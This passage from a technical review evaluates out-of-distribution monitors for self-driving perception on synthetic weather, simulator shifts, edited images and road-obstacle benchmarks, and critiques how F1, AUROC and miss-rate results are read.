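The simplest way to compare scores from different families is to add rain, fog, darkness, blur or noise to frames of normal driving and measure how well each score separates the altered frames (OOD) from the normal ones (ID). A simulator can change the weather or the position of the sun before it draws the scene, while a filter changes the pixels of a finished image from a simulator or a real camera.

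Researchers simulate bad weather partly because real images of it are scarce. Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Simulation also lets researchers keep the streets and camera the same, so a rise in the score cannot come from a new city or a different lens. They also know which frames are altered and can make the change weaker or stronger.

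These alterations are nearly all covariate shifts, so a good result is not evidence that a score will detect an unfamiliar object, such as a sofa in the lane. The software may also leave traces in the image that real weather would not, and these traces can affect the score.

### Fog at three strengths

Foggy Cityscapes consists of clear photographs from Cityscapes with uniform fog added by the Koschmieder model:

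I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the colour of a pixel in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, and d is the distance in metres to whatever the pixel shows. The fog density β determines t, the share of light that gets through. A car 50 metres away keeps 78% of its contrast when β is 0.005, but only 37% when β is 0.02.

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) trained a segmentation network called U3HS on the clear images. They averaged its features over each image and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the averages. The score is the negative of the mixture's density. The table's last column gives the network's segmentation quality, measured as the mean overlap between predicted and true regions.

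| Fog density β | Contrast left at 50 m | AUROC | FPR95 | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 78% | 0.678 | 84% | 58.8% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 0.872 | 45% | 56.2% |
| 0.02 | 37% | 0.985 | 7% | 51.9% |

The same detector is poor, decent or excellent depending only on β. Schmidt and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.845 for Foggy Cityscapes as a whole, which is the average of the three rows. On a benchmark with only the densest fog, the AUROC would have been 0.985.

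Mixing the densities affects FPR95 differently. FPR95 for all the fog together is 64%, well above the 45% average of the three rows. This suggests that the threshold is set to catch 95% of the foggy frames, since a threshold fixed on the clear frames would give exactly the average. To catch 95% of the mixture, the detector has to catch most of the light fog too, so it raises more false alarms on clear frames.

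Schmidt and colleagues argue that failing to detect light fog matters less because light fog barely affects the segmentation. The last column is consistent with this, but results at only three fog densities are limited evidence of a relationship.

A nearest-neighbour score on the same features did about as well as the mixture, with an AUROC of 0.851 in fog. In synthetic rain the two scores reached 0.989 and 0.991. The network's pixel-by-pixel uncertainty, averaged over the frame, performed at about chance in fog (0.502) and below chance in rain (0.446). Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the average hides how the uncertainty is spread over the image, and that these estimates respond better to small unknown objects than to a change in the whole frame.

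The mixture did better on real bad weather than on synthetic fog. It reached 0.999 on ACDC, a set of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. But it also reached 0.999 on A2D2, another street dataset, which Schmidt and colleagues chose as a minor change of domain. The detector may therefore be responding mostly to a different camera and different streets, not to the weather. In Foggy Cityscapes the fog is the only difference, so it is the harder and more informative test for a monitor meant to detect fog.

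To combine the same fog with unknown objects, Schmidt and colleagues added it to the photographs of small obstacles in Lost and Found. The average precision of U3HS fell from 55.8% in clear air to 50.1% in the densest fog, and its FPR95 rose from 26% to 41%. The average precision of a second network, Prior2Former, rose from 66.6% to 69.6%, and its FPR95 barely changed. Fog can weaken obstacle detection in one network but not in another, and testing fog and obstacles separately would not reveal this difference.

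### Ten shifts in a driving simulator

Mao and colleagues tested many more kinds of change in the CARLA simulator. Their normal frames show a town at noon in clear weather, with up to 20 self-driving vehicles on the road. They produced ten shifts by changing the simulator's weather and sun settings and by running scripts on the images. Each test used equal numbers of ID and OOD frames, and they reported the F1 score at a single threshold.

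The baselines are SelfOracle, which uses reconstruction error, and three versions of the distance from the mean feature vector. One version uses features from a small VAE trained on the normal frames. The other two use features from ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), both pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The language column gives results for the best variant that uses CLIP to compare frames with sentences.

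| Shift | SelfOracle | VAE | ResNet | ViT | Best language variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 88.0 | 62.9 | 66.6 | 70.1 | 67.1 |
| Snow | 88.7 | 79.9 | 78.3 | 66.9 | 88.3 |
| Night | 60.1 | 78.8 | 95.6 | 67.6 | 94.4 |
| Brightness | 88.8 | 64.8 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| Fog | 60.6 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 75.7 | 69.2 |
| Contrast | 89.1 | 63.7 | 79.1 | 68.4 | 84.9 |
| Defocus blur | 59.8 | 63.8 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 88.5 |
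| Gaussian noise | 81.8 | 63.6 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 94.0 |
| Glass blur | 59.9 | 63.8 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 77.8 |
| Motion blur | 60.1 | 63.8 | 89.3 | 71.9 | 95.0 |
| Mean | 73.7 | 66.8 | 81.9 | 73.4 | 83.6 |
| Standard deviation across shifts | 13.7 | 6.3 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 9.8 |

SelfOracle beats ResNet by 21 points in rain but loses to it by 35 at night. Among these five columns, SelfOracle is best on four shifts, ResNet on four and the language variant on two. Someone who chose SelfOracle after testing only rain and snow would have ruled it out if they had tested only night and blur instead.

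SelfOracle's results fall into two groups, probably because of how it works. Its five low scores are for night, fog and the three kinds of blur, which remove detail or contrast and so make the image easier to reconstruct. If fog cuts the contrast to 37% of its original level and the autoencoder's relative errors stay the same, the squared error falls to about 14% of its former value, so the foggy frame looks more familiar than the clear one. Rain, snow and noise add fine detail, which raises the error.

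The language variant did poorly in rain. Mao and colleagues attribute this to using the same sentences for every shift and propose a separate set for each type of scene. That could well help, but a developer would need to know in advance which scenes to write sentences for.

### Reading an F1 score when half the frames are OOD

An F1 of 66 may suggest that a detector is right about two times in three. It can mean much less. With N frames of each kind, the detector makes N · TPR correct alarms and N · FPR false ones, and misses N · (1 − TPR) frames. Putting these counts into the definition of F1 gives

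F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR)

N drops out, so with equal classes the two rates determine F1 completely. The table applies the formula to some simple cases.

| Detector | TPR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every frame | 100% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Alarm on a random 90% of frames | 90% | 90% | 64.3 |
| Alarm on a random 10% of frames | 10% | 10% | 16.7 |
| About half the OOD frames caught, few false alarms | 55% | 10% | 66.7 |
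| Every OOD frame caught, few false alarms | 100% | 10% | 95.2 |

The last row gives roughly the highest score possible with a threshold that passes 90% of normal frames, which is Mao and colleagues' example setting. ResNet scored slightly higher, 95.8, on defocus and glass blur, so its false alarm rate there was at most 8.9%. It must also have caught nearly every blurred frame.

The low values are ambiguous. ResNet's 66.6 in rain could come from a somewhat useful detector that catches 55% of the rainy frames with a 10% false alarm rate, or from one that flags nearly every frame. In the full table, which includes all the language variants, about a quarter of the 280 results are below 66.7 and almost half are below 70.

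The low values favour the second explanation. If every threshold had produced 10% false alarms, a score that did not respond to a shift would have an F1 near 16.7, but the lowest value in the full table is 59.8. The VAE's results for eight different shifts all lie between 62.9 and 64.8, close to the 64.3 that random alarms on 90% of frames would give. With 10% false alarms, these results would mean that rain, brightness and motion blur each triggered alarms on about half the shifted frames, which is hard to explain. More likely, the detectors raised alarms on most frames, both normal and shifted. This is harder to rule out because the paper is inconsistent about which side of the threshold counts as anomalous. Reporting TPR and FPR separately would have settled the question.

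### A lead of 1.7 points

Mao and colleagues conclude that language with anomalous descriptions is the best method, based on a mean of 83.6 against 81.9 for ResNet. This lead is small compared with the variation between shifts. The language variant is 24.5 points ahead on Gaussian noise and 18 behind on glass blur, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 12 points across the ten shifts. Without Gaussian noise, ResNet leads by 83.2 to 82.4. The standard deviations in the table describe variation between shifts rather than margins of error, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

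The winning row is also the only one of 24 language variants with a higher mean than ResNet. The average over all 24 is 75.7. Some of the winner's lead is likely to be luck, because it was picked from 24 versions on the test data, while ResNet had only one version.

Some variants append ordinary image features to the language features in different proportions, which gives a rough check on how much luck might affect the results. In one series, making the image features two, three and four times as long gives means of 73.0, 78.4 and 73.9. Nothing in the method suggests that three should work best, and the best ratio is different in the two other series. If a small design choice can move the mean by about five points, a difference of 1.7 can't establish that language features are better.

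The winning row uses a different set of sentences from the basic anomalous version, whose mean was 76.9. The paper labels the winning row with a factor of two, which presumably means twice as many sentences, since repeating the same list would leave the cosine unchanged. The extra sentences may have helped, but a fair test would fix the sentences first and then evaluate them on new shifts.

### Whether one family does better overall

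Distance scores did better in a broader comparison of nine detectors, which used simulated and real driving images with three weather transformations and four kinds of adversarial attack. They had the best and most consistent results overall, with density scores close behind. Reconstruction and GAN-based scores varied more from one alteration to the next. None of the nine detectors was language-guided.

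SelfOracle's results in CARLA match this, since they have the largest standard deviation across shifts in the full table. The near tie between the nearest-neighbour and mixture scores in fog and rain also matches this. When both scores use the same features, the choice between distance and density seems to matter little.

However, the features matter a great deal. In the CARLA test, the VAE, ViT and ResNet columns all use a distance from the mean, but their average F1 scores are 66.8, 73.4 and 81.9 respectively. The VAE version has the lowest average F1 of all 28 methods, even though distance-based methods did best in the other tests. A distance score is therefore a decent starting point for a developer, provided that a good network supplies the features.

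### Severity and the marks of the software

The severity of a shift can affect which of two detectors ranks higher, as well as their individual results. Suppose that two monitors have the same false alarm rate. Monitor A detects 40% of frames in light fog, 60% in medium fog and 80% in heavy fog, and monitor B detects 10%, 70% and 100%. A is better in light fog and B is better in heavy fog, but both average 60%, so their overall ranking depends on the mix of fog densities in the test set. Mao and colleagues do not report how strong their ten shifts were, so a comparison between, for example, their rain and their fog has little meaning.

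Experimenters have good reasons to choose a range where the results change. To imitate sensor failure, Schmidt and colleagues covered part of each image with a white box of one of 20 sizes, from 0.7% to 11.9% of its area. They left out smaller boxes because the detector did not find them reliably, and detection was perfect with larger ones. Within this range, AUROC rises almost without exception as the box grows, which is useful for ranking the severity of known damage. An average over the 20 sizes would mean less, because the researchers chose the range based on the detector's performance.

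Altering even a single pixel in a driving image, as an ageing image sensor might, can noticeably change the performance of current OOD detectors. One wrong pixel adds at most 0.0000005 to the mean squared error of a two-megapixel frame with values between 0 and 1, so the networks must amplify the change as they compute the score. Tests with dirt on the lens, bad weather and motion blur have also exposed weaknesses in every method tried.

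This sensitivity is a problem for the experiments because rotating, resizing or compressing images can also affect OOD detectors in unexpected ways. If a fog filter saves foggy frames with stronger compression than the clear ones, a detector could separate the two sets by compression and appear to detect fog. A simple control is to pass the normal frames through the same software with the fog set to zero. If a score still separates these frames from the originals, it is responding to the processing.

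Results from general photographs give further reason to doubt that digital changes can stand in for real ones. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduces ImageNet-ES, a test set with real variation in lighting and camera settings, and reports that existing OOD detectors do not handle this variation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares real and generated images at graded levels of shift. Almost all methods showed a negative correlation with the level of covariate shift on real photographs, while many showed a positive one on generated images. One method, GradNorm, also did much worse on the generated images. A ranking on synthetic images may therefore not hold for real ones, even when the kind of shift has the same name.

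### Detection under adversarial change

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that causes a neural network to make a mistake. The comparison of nine detectors uses attacked images as another kind of OOD image for the monitor to flag. An attacker who knows about the monitor may instead try to make an unfamiliar image look familiar to it, and a monitor that did well in the comparison could still miss such an image.

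Even the first task depends on the attack. *AD²* (2026) tests three attacks on a simulated car with three cameras in CARLA. Frames from the image-blurring attack separated visibly from clean ones, while frames from the other two attacks overlapped with normal driving. A monitor tested only on the blurring attack would look much safer than it is.

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, studied the second task on small photographs, with CIFAR-10 as the ID images and house numbers as the OOD images. They started with detectors that scored almost the same on the ordinary test, then searched for variations of the house numbers that each detector rated as most familiar. The table gives AUROC for four of the detectors. A value below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the chosen OOD images as more familiar than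 the real ID images.

| Detector | Ordinary images | Faint noise | Colour changes | Newly generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM (outlier exposure with adversarial training) | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| CSI (several scores on self-supervised features) | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

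On ordinary images, the four methods differ by 0.005. Under faint noise, ATOM hardly changes, while the other three perform much closer to chance. On newly generated images of house numbers, CSI does much better than the other three, and ATOM does no better than plain outlier exposure. Training against one type of change evidently gives little protection against another.

The tasks differ, which may explain why the Mahalanobis result seems at odds with the success of distance scores on driving images. The driving tests measured whether a detector flags an attacked frame, while Yoon and colleagues looked for images that defeat the detector. The detectors here are several years old and none uses a vision foundation model, so the exact figures may not apply to current monitors.

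The colour column covers changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, which all vary with the light and the camera, so it is relevant to driving even without an attacker. However, the search picks the worst combination of these changes, not a typical one. A driving benchmark could search its weather settings in the same way, instead of reporting results at three fixed fog densities. It could look for the combination of fog, light and blur that a monitor scores as most familiar, and check whether the perception network still works there.

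## Comparisons on recorded and edited street images

Researchers can also test a monitor on photographs from existing street datasets. They fit the monitor to one dataset and use held-out images from the same dataset as ID. The OOD images may come from a different place, such as Indian roads, or they may be frames from the ID dataset with an object or rain added by software. The monitor gives each frame one score.

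This design needs no new labels, because every frame from the second source counts as OOD. But any difference between the two sources can raise the AUROC, including differences that don't matter for driving.

### Cityscapes against eight other sets

The main evidence comes from Keser and colleagues, who tested four families of vision foundation models: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO. DINO and DINOv2 learn from images without labels, and Grounding DINO is an object detector that finds things named in a text. The tests used only the models' image encoders, in 19 versions.

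They combined each encoder with five of the scores from "Density and distance scores": average cosine similarity to the training images, cosine similarity to their mean, a one-class SVM, a Gaussian mixture and a normalizing flow. The table lists the tests.

| Kind of shift | ID frames | OOD frames |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Cityscapes | Lost and Found, with real items on German streets |
| Objects | Cityscapes | Cityscapes frames with inserted objects |
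| Weather and lens | Cityscapes | Cityscapes frames with synthetic fog, lens flare or raindrops |
| Weather | ACDC, clear weather | ACDC in fog, rain, snow or darkness |
| Both | Cityscapes | Obstacle images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, or Indian roads |

ACDC pairs each bad-weather image with a clear one from the same location. Keser and colleagues therefore fitted a separate monitor to ACDC's clear training images, which makes the ACDC test the best-controlled of the tests on real photographs.

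The paper calculates FPR95 with ID frames as the positive class. If OOD frames are the positive class instead, the same number is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate, and the figures below are given as miss rates.

### The best score depends on the features

The next table gives AUROC on the two object tests for one encoder each from Grounding DINO (SwinB), CLIP (RN50x64) and DINOv2 (ViT-G/14). "Real" means Lost and Found, and "inserted" means the edited Cityscapes frames.

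| Score | Grounding DINO, real | Grounding DINO, inserted | CLIP, real | CLIP, inserted | DINOv2, real | DINOv2, inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Similarity to the mean | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| One-class SVM | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
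| Normalizing flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

With Grounding DINO features, how well the monitor detects inserted objects depends strongly on the score. Average similarity reaches 0.60, the mixture 0.76 and the flow 0.99. With CLIP features, the results of the five scores differ by at most 0.01 on the same images. On real obstacles, the flow is the best score for Grounding DINO and the worst for the other two encoders.

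Keser and colleagues attribute the Grounding DINO result to the encoder's design, which combines local and global views of the image, and conclude that such features need a suitable density model. There may be a more specific reason, which they did not test. As in the Mahalanobis example with sky and road brightness, an inserted object may shift the features only slightly, but in a direction in which the features of ordinary street images hardly vary. A mixture or a flow can give that direction extra weight, which cosine similarity does not.

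The edited images also favour the flow in general. On inserted objects, the flow has the best or joint-best AUROC with 18 of the 19 encoders. On real obstacles, it does so with only 4, while the mixture is best or joint best with 12. Someone who tested only on edited images would therefore have recommended a flow for almost any encoder.

The combination of Grounding DINO and a flow is still the strongest overall, but its results call for some caution because it was identified as the best of 95 combinations on the same test images. SwinT, a smaller version of the same encoder, does slightly better on real obstacles (0.96), but it misses 20% of inserted objects, compared with 2% for the larger SwinB. The result for real obstacles therefore looks more stable than the near-perfect one for inserted objects. SwinB is also the slowest of the 19 encoders, processing 16 full-resolution frames per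 second on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 64 for CLIP's smallest ResNet.

Miss rates can differ widely even when AUROC is the same. CLIP with a Gaussian mixture has an AUROC of 0.94 on both object sets, but it misses 23% of the real obstacle frames and 53% of the edited ones. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so good results at looser thresholds can offset poor results at a strict one. With an AUROC of 0.94, this monitor must catch at least about three quarters of the edited frames at a threshold that produces false alarms on 20% of ordinary frames, but a car could hardly tolerate that many false alarms.

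### Fog, night and two kinds of rain

For weather, the table gives miss rates with a normalizing flow and the same three encoders.

| Shift | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 47% | 80% |
| Synthetic raindrops | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 31% |
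| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 28% |

Fog density matters as much here as it did in the tests by Schmidt and colleagues. Grounding DINO misses none of the dense fog but over a third of the light fog. The paper labels the two densities 0.05 and 0.2, which are probably the standard β values of 0.005 and 0.02 with the decimal point misplaced.

The two rain tests use very different images. The synthetic images show drops on the camera lens, while ACDC's, according to Keser and colleagues, mostly show the aftermath of rain, such as wet roads. Grounding DINO detects all of the synthetic rain images but misses 35% of ACDC's, so a developer who had tested only on synthetic rain would have been far too confident.

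The order of the scores can also reverse between kinds of weather. With a medium-sized CLIP encoder (RN50x4), no single score is best in all of them. At night, average similarity has an AUROC of 0.98 and the flow has 0.83. In dense synthetic fog, the flow has 0.96 and average similarity has 0.90.

DINOv2's weak results may stem from its training data, which included Cityscapes and ACDC. Keser and colleagues consider whether this overlap gave it an unfair advantage and dismiss the concern because other models did better. But the overlap could also have been a handicap. A model trained on foggy and snowy street images may represent them much like clear ones, which helps recognition but makes the weather harder for a monitor to detect. This is an inference, since the comparison includes no version of DINOv2 trained without those images.

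### Scores from a segmentation network

Keser and colleagues also compared their monitors with seven older methods, all running on DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The table shows AUROC for five of these methods, followed by three monitors with separate encoders.

| Features | Score | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Dense fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
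| DeepLabV3+ | Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| DeepLabV3+ | Entropy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| DeepLabV3+ | Maximum logit | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| DeepLabV3+ | Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| DeepLabV3+ | GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | Gaussian mixture | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50, trained as part of CLIP | Gaussian mixture | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
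| Grounding DINO | Normalizing flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GradNorm measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to push its output towards equal probabilities for all classes. It detects dense fog almost perfectly but does slightly worse than guessing on inserted objects. Keser and colleagues suggest that it responds to changes in the whole image, which an inserted object doesn't cause. If the test included only fog and rain, GradNorm would look about as good as their best monitor, without needing a second large network.

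The two ResNet-50 rows compare similar architectures with different training. CLIP's version is better on objects, while the ImageNet version is better on synthetic weather. The ImageNet version's advantage in weather may not hold when a flow replaces the mixture. For fog, the paper's comparison table then gives CLIP's version an AUROC of 0.86, below the ImageNet version's 0.93, but the full results in the appendix give CLIP's version 0.94. The 0.86 figure is identical to the one-class SVM's result, so it is probably a copying error, which would make the two encoders about equal in fog.

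Features from autoencoders trained on Cityscapes did much worse than either. Their best AUROC across the five scores was 0.77 on real obstacles and 0.63 in synthetic rain. Learning to reconstruct street images evidently does not produce features that reliably separate familiar streets from unfamiliar ones.

### Why energy scores at chance

The energy score's four results are all within 0.01 of guessing, but they are weak evidence that the score itself is poor. A segmentation network computes an energy for every pixel, so about two million values must be combined into one number per frame, and the paper does not state how. If they were simply averaged, a small obstacle would barely change the result. For example, suppose the average energy of ordinary frames has a standard deviation of 0.3, and an obstacle covers 0.5% of the frame and raises the energy there by 5. The frame's average then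 rises by only 0.025, which gives an AUROC of about 0.52.

Schmidt and colleagues also found that averaged pixel uncertainty was at chance in dense fog. Dilution cannot explain this, because fog changes nearly every pixel, but increases in one part of the image may cancel decreases in another. Pooling is therefore the more likely cause in both cases, although this is also an inference. A fairer comparison would also test the mean of the highest 1% of pixel scores, or the maximum within the road area. Until someone runs it, these figures are weak evidence against confidence scores, which researchers usually apply to individual pixels when looking for obstacles.

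### Why nearest neighbours do badly

The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.42 in synthetic rain, which means that rainy frames were usually closer to the training images than clear ones were. This seems to contradict the comparison of nine detectors in the previous section, where distance scores came first. Keser and colleagues attribute the result to feature similarity, which they consider unreliable when scenes vary a lot in content.

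The paper's own results suggest that the difference comes from the features. The paper tests nearest neighbours only on DeepLabV3+ and the density scores only on other encoders, so its table changes the score and the encoder at the same time. With CLIP features, average cosine similarity, an even simpler kind of distance, reaches 0.94 on real obstacles, as high as the mixture.

Nearest-neighbour scores on strong features also do well on images other than street scenes. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the ID images are photographs of 1,000 everyday classes. A nearest-neighbour score on DINOv2 features has an average AUROC of 0.922, slightly above the 0.908 of MCM, the CLIP score based on class names. At 5% false alarms, the average miss rate is 28% for the nearest-neighbour score and 43% for MCM.

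Even features from a segmentation network can be good enough to detect fog. Schmidt and colleagues also used a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, and their nearest-neighbour score averaged 0.851 over three densities of the same synthetic fog. Keser and colleagues measured 0.57 on the densest fog alone, which should be the easiest to detect. The method and the test images are nearly the same in both studies, so the difference probably comes from the network, the layer that supplied the features, or how the researchers pooled the features over the frame.

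### What a monitor can detect besides the hazard

Two datasets recorded in different places differ in much more than their hazards. The camera, its height above the road, the image compression, the buildings and the road surface may all differ too. Schmidt and colleagues compared two such datasets when they got their near-perfect result on a second set of ordinary street images.

The combined tests of Keser and colleagues show the same problem. Most of the encoders in their summary have a miss rate at or near 0 on both SegmentMeIfYouCan and the Indian roads. They attribute this to the larger shift, since both content and appearance differ from Cityscapes. But DINOv2's ViT-L/14 encoder with a Gaussian mixture misses none of the obstacle images in SegmentMeIfYouCan, even though it misses 52% of the real obstacle frames in Lost and Found, 74% of the frames with inserted objects and 84% of the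 frames with dense fog. The monitor is probably detecting that the images come from a different source, since it is poor at detecting objects and weather separately and so is unlikely to be perfect at detecting their combination.

Lost and Found is a better match for Cityscapes, because its images come from German streets in similar conditions. But several scores detect its obstacles and fail on inserted ones. GradNorm falls from 0.80 to 0.45, nearest neighbours from 0.68 to 0.49 and average similarity on Grounding DINO features from 0.88 to 0.60. The edited frames show ordinary Cityscapes streets around the inserted objects, so the simplest explanation is that part of the success on Lost and Found comes from its streets rather than its obstacles. The inserted objects may also be harder to detect. Adding obstacle-free frames from the Lost and Found streets to the ID set would show whether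 the streets contribute to the higher results.

Edited images remove the difference in location, but the editing can leave traces. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint a square region of a Cityscapes frame with the requested object, then resized the result and pasted it back. They filtered out images with visible colour mismatches. Generation and resizing can still change the noise and sharpness inside the square in ways that a person would miss but a neural network might detect. A monitor could then detect the patch without detecting the object.

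Similar artifacts have spoiled tests on general photographs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) excluded two popular OOD sets because obvious traces of processing made detection trivial. There is no direct evidence that the same happened with the inserted objects, but the results fit that explanation, since a flow can pick up faint changes and does best on edited images with nearly every encoder. A control similar to the one for fog filters would be to repaint a square of empty road with the same software and check whether the monitor still raises an alarm.

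Loiseau and colleagues tested 40 segmentation networks on edited images and on real photographs of unknown objects, and the two sets of results correlated strongly. For generated weather, the correlation between segmentation quality on synthetic and real images was 0.85 at night, 0.86 in rain and 0.77 in fog. Synthetic images can therefore help to rank segmentation networks. Unlike these networks, frame-level monitors can succeed by detecting that an image is synthetic, so the correlations don't extend to them. Among the 19 monitors with a Gaussian mixture, the one using Grounding DINO's SwinT encoder is second best on real obstacles and second worst on inserted ones.

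### Filtering Indian streets

Keser and colleagues also tested whether the score is useful to a perception network. They ran segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on images of Indian roads, and used their best monitor, Grounding DINO with a flow, to rank those images by similarity to Cityscapes. They then measured segmentation overlap (mIoU) again after discarding the least similar images, as shown in the table.

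| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most similar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most similar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most similar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

The overlap rises at every step for all three networks, so the ranking contains information about segmentation quality. This is more convincing than another high AUROC because all the images come from the same dataset, so the monitor cannot succeed by telling two datasets apart. The monitor also works without any information about the network it is supposed to protect.

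The gain is modest for the number of images discarded. mIoU is only roughly an average over images, but treating it as one gives the discarded three quarters an overlap of about 42%, compared with 49% for the rest. The images the monitor discarded are somewhat harder, but the network handles most of them almost as well as the rest. Mean accuracy per class, the study's other measure, rises by only 2.4 points for ResNet-50 and falls slightly between the last two steps for the other two networks.

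The thresholds are a bigger problem, because Keser and colleagues chose them to keep fixed shares of the Indian images. With the threshold from the main tests, which lets 95% of Cityscapes frames pass, the same monitor has a miss rate of 0 on Indian roads. Practically every Indian frame would trigger an alarm, including the quarter ranked safest in the filtering test. A car with this monitor would not drive in India at all, even though its segmentation there is often usable. A developer would need Indian images to set a new threshold and get the benefit shown in the table.

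The test also doesn't measure what happens after a frame is rejected. As Keser and colleagues acknowledge, removing rejected frames amounts to assuming a fully reliable handover to a fully reliable backup driver. They did not compare their ranking with one that takes less compute, such as a ranking by the segmentation network's own confidence or by image brightness. The experiment shows that similarity to the training data predicts segmentation quality to some degree, but not that this requires a foundation model or that the car would be safer.

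### When harmless changes count as familiar

All these tests count a foggy street without obstacles as OOD. Full-spectrum evaluation instead counts only new content as OOD. It puts images of familiar classes with an altered appearance in the ID test set, so flagging them as OOD is an error.

Zhang and colleagues applied this rule to a classifier of 1,000 everyday categories. They added corrupted versions of the images (noise, blur, fog and so on at five strengths), drawings and other renditions of the same classes, and newly collected photographs to the ordinary ID test set. They argue that a person asked to label dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown.

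Most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on the harder group of OOD images. The table shows four methods. SHE compares features with stored patterns from the training images, and MOS trains the classifier on a two-level hierarchy of classes.

| Method | Standard AUROC | Full-spectrum AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.608 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 |
| GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 |
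| MOS | 0.729 | 0.662 |

The order is exactly reversed. Both columns use the same OOD images and classifiers, so the reversal comes entirely from the choice of which images count as familiar. Training on more varied images reduces the drop in performance. When Zhang and colleagues used a classifier trained with AugMix, which randomly mixes altered copies of each image, SHE's full-spectrum AUROC rose from 0.612 to 0.697, the best result in this test.

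The rule could greatly change the AUROC of driving monitors. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.95 for obstacles on clear streets, and an equal number of foggy, obstacle-free streets is added to the ID set. If fog leaves the scores unchanged, the AUROC stays at 0.95. If every foggy street scores higher than every obstacle, the monitor ranks all of the added pairs incorrectly and the AUROC drops to 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. The published results don't show which case is closer to the truth, because Keser and colleagues compare fog and obstacles only with clear frames, not with each other.

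Under full-spectrum rules, the results of their best monitor, Grounding DINO with a flow, would probably drop the most. They designed it to detect objects and weather with a single score, and it flags nearly all dense fog, snow and darkness. DINOv2 does poorly in the weather tests because it misses so much of the fog, but it might do well under full-spectrum rules for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier on DINOv2 features beat a conventionally trained network in all their OOD tests, including the full-spectrum ones.

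Neither rule fits driving without adjustment, because fog can impair a car's perception. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, segmentation got worse as the fog thickened. A developer might reasonably count light fog as familiar and dense fog as a reason for an alarm, but the threshold between them depends on how many errors the car can tolerate.

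## Benchmarks of unknown objects on the road

The benchmarks in this section test whether a detector can locate an unknown object, such as a lost tyre, whereas a frame-level monitor can raise an alarm without locating it. Most of the benchmarks score every pixel, and a few score bounding boxes.

In a pixel benchmark, the ID and OOD pixels come from the same photograph. A detector that only responds to a different camera or city raises the scores of both a tyre on the road and the road around it, which does not help it distinguish them. When a benchmark compares whole frames from two datasets, the same detector can separate them by camera or city alone.

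### Labelling the unknown

An object is "unknown" only relative to a list of known classes. Most entrants train on Cityscapes, so the benchmarks treat its 19 evaluation classes as known. In SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues label each pixel as anomaly, not anomaly or void. Anything that fits a Cityscapes class is not an anomaly, even a car in a novel colour. The results exclude void pixels, which cover ambiguous cases and things outside the 19 classes that pose no hazard, such as distant mountains and street lights.

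The boundary between known and unknown objects can still be unclear, for example between a car and a rickshaw. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore has a second track for obstacles. Any object surrounded by drivable road counts as an obstacle, whatever its class, and everything beyond the road is labeled void.

The void regions can be very large. Chan and colleagues measured the pixel shares in the table. The last column is also roughly the average precision (AP) of a random guess.

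| Test set | Test images | Test labels | Pixels that count | Anomalous share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,203 | Public | 15% | 0.8% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | Hidden | 81% (validation images) | 0.3% (validation images) |
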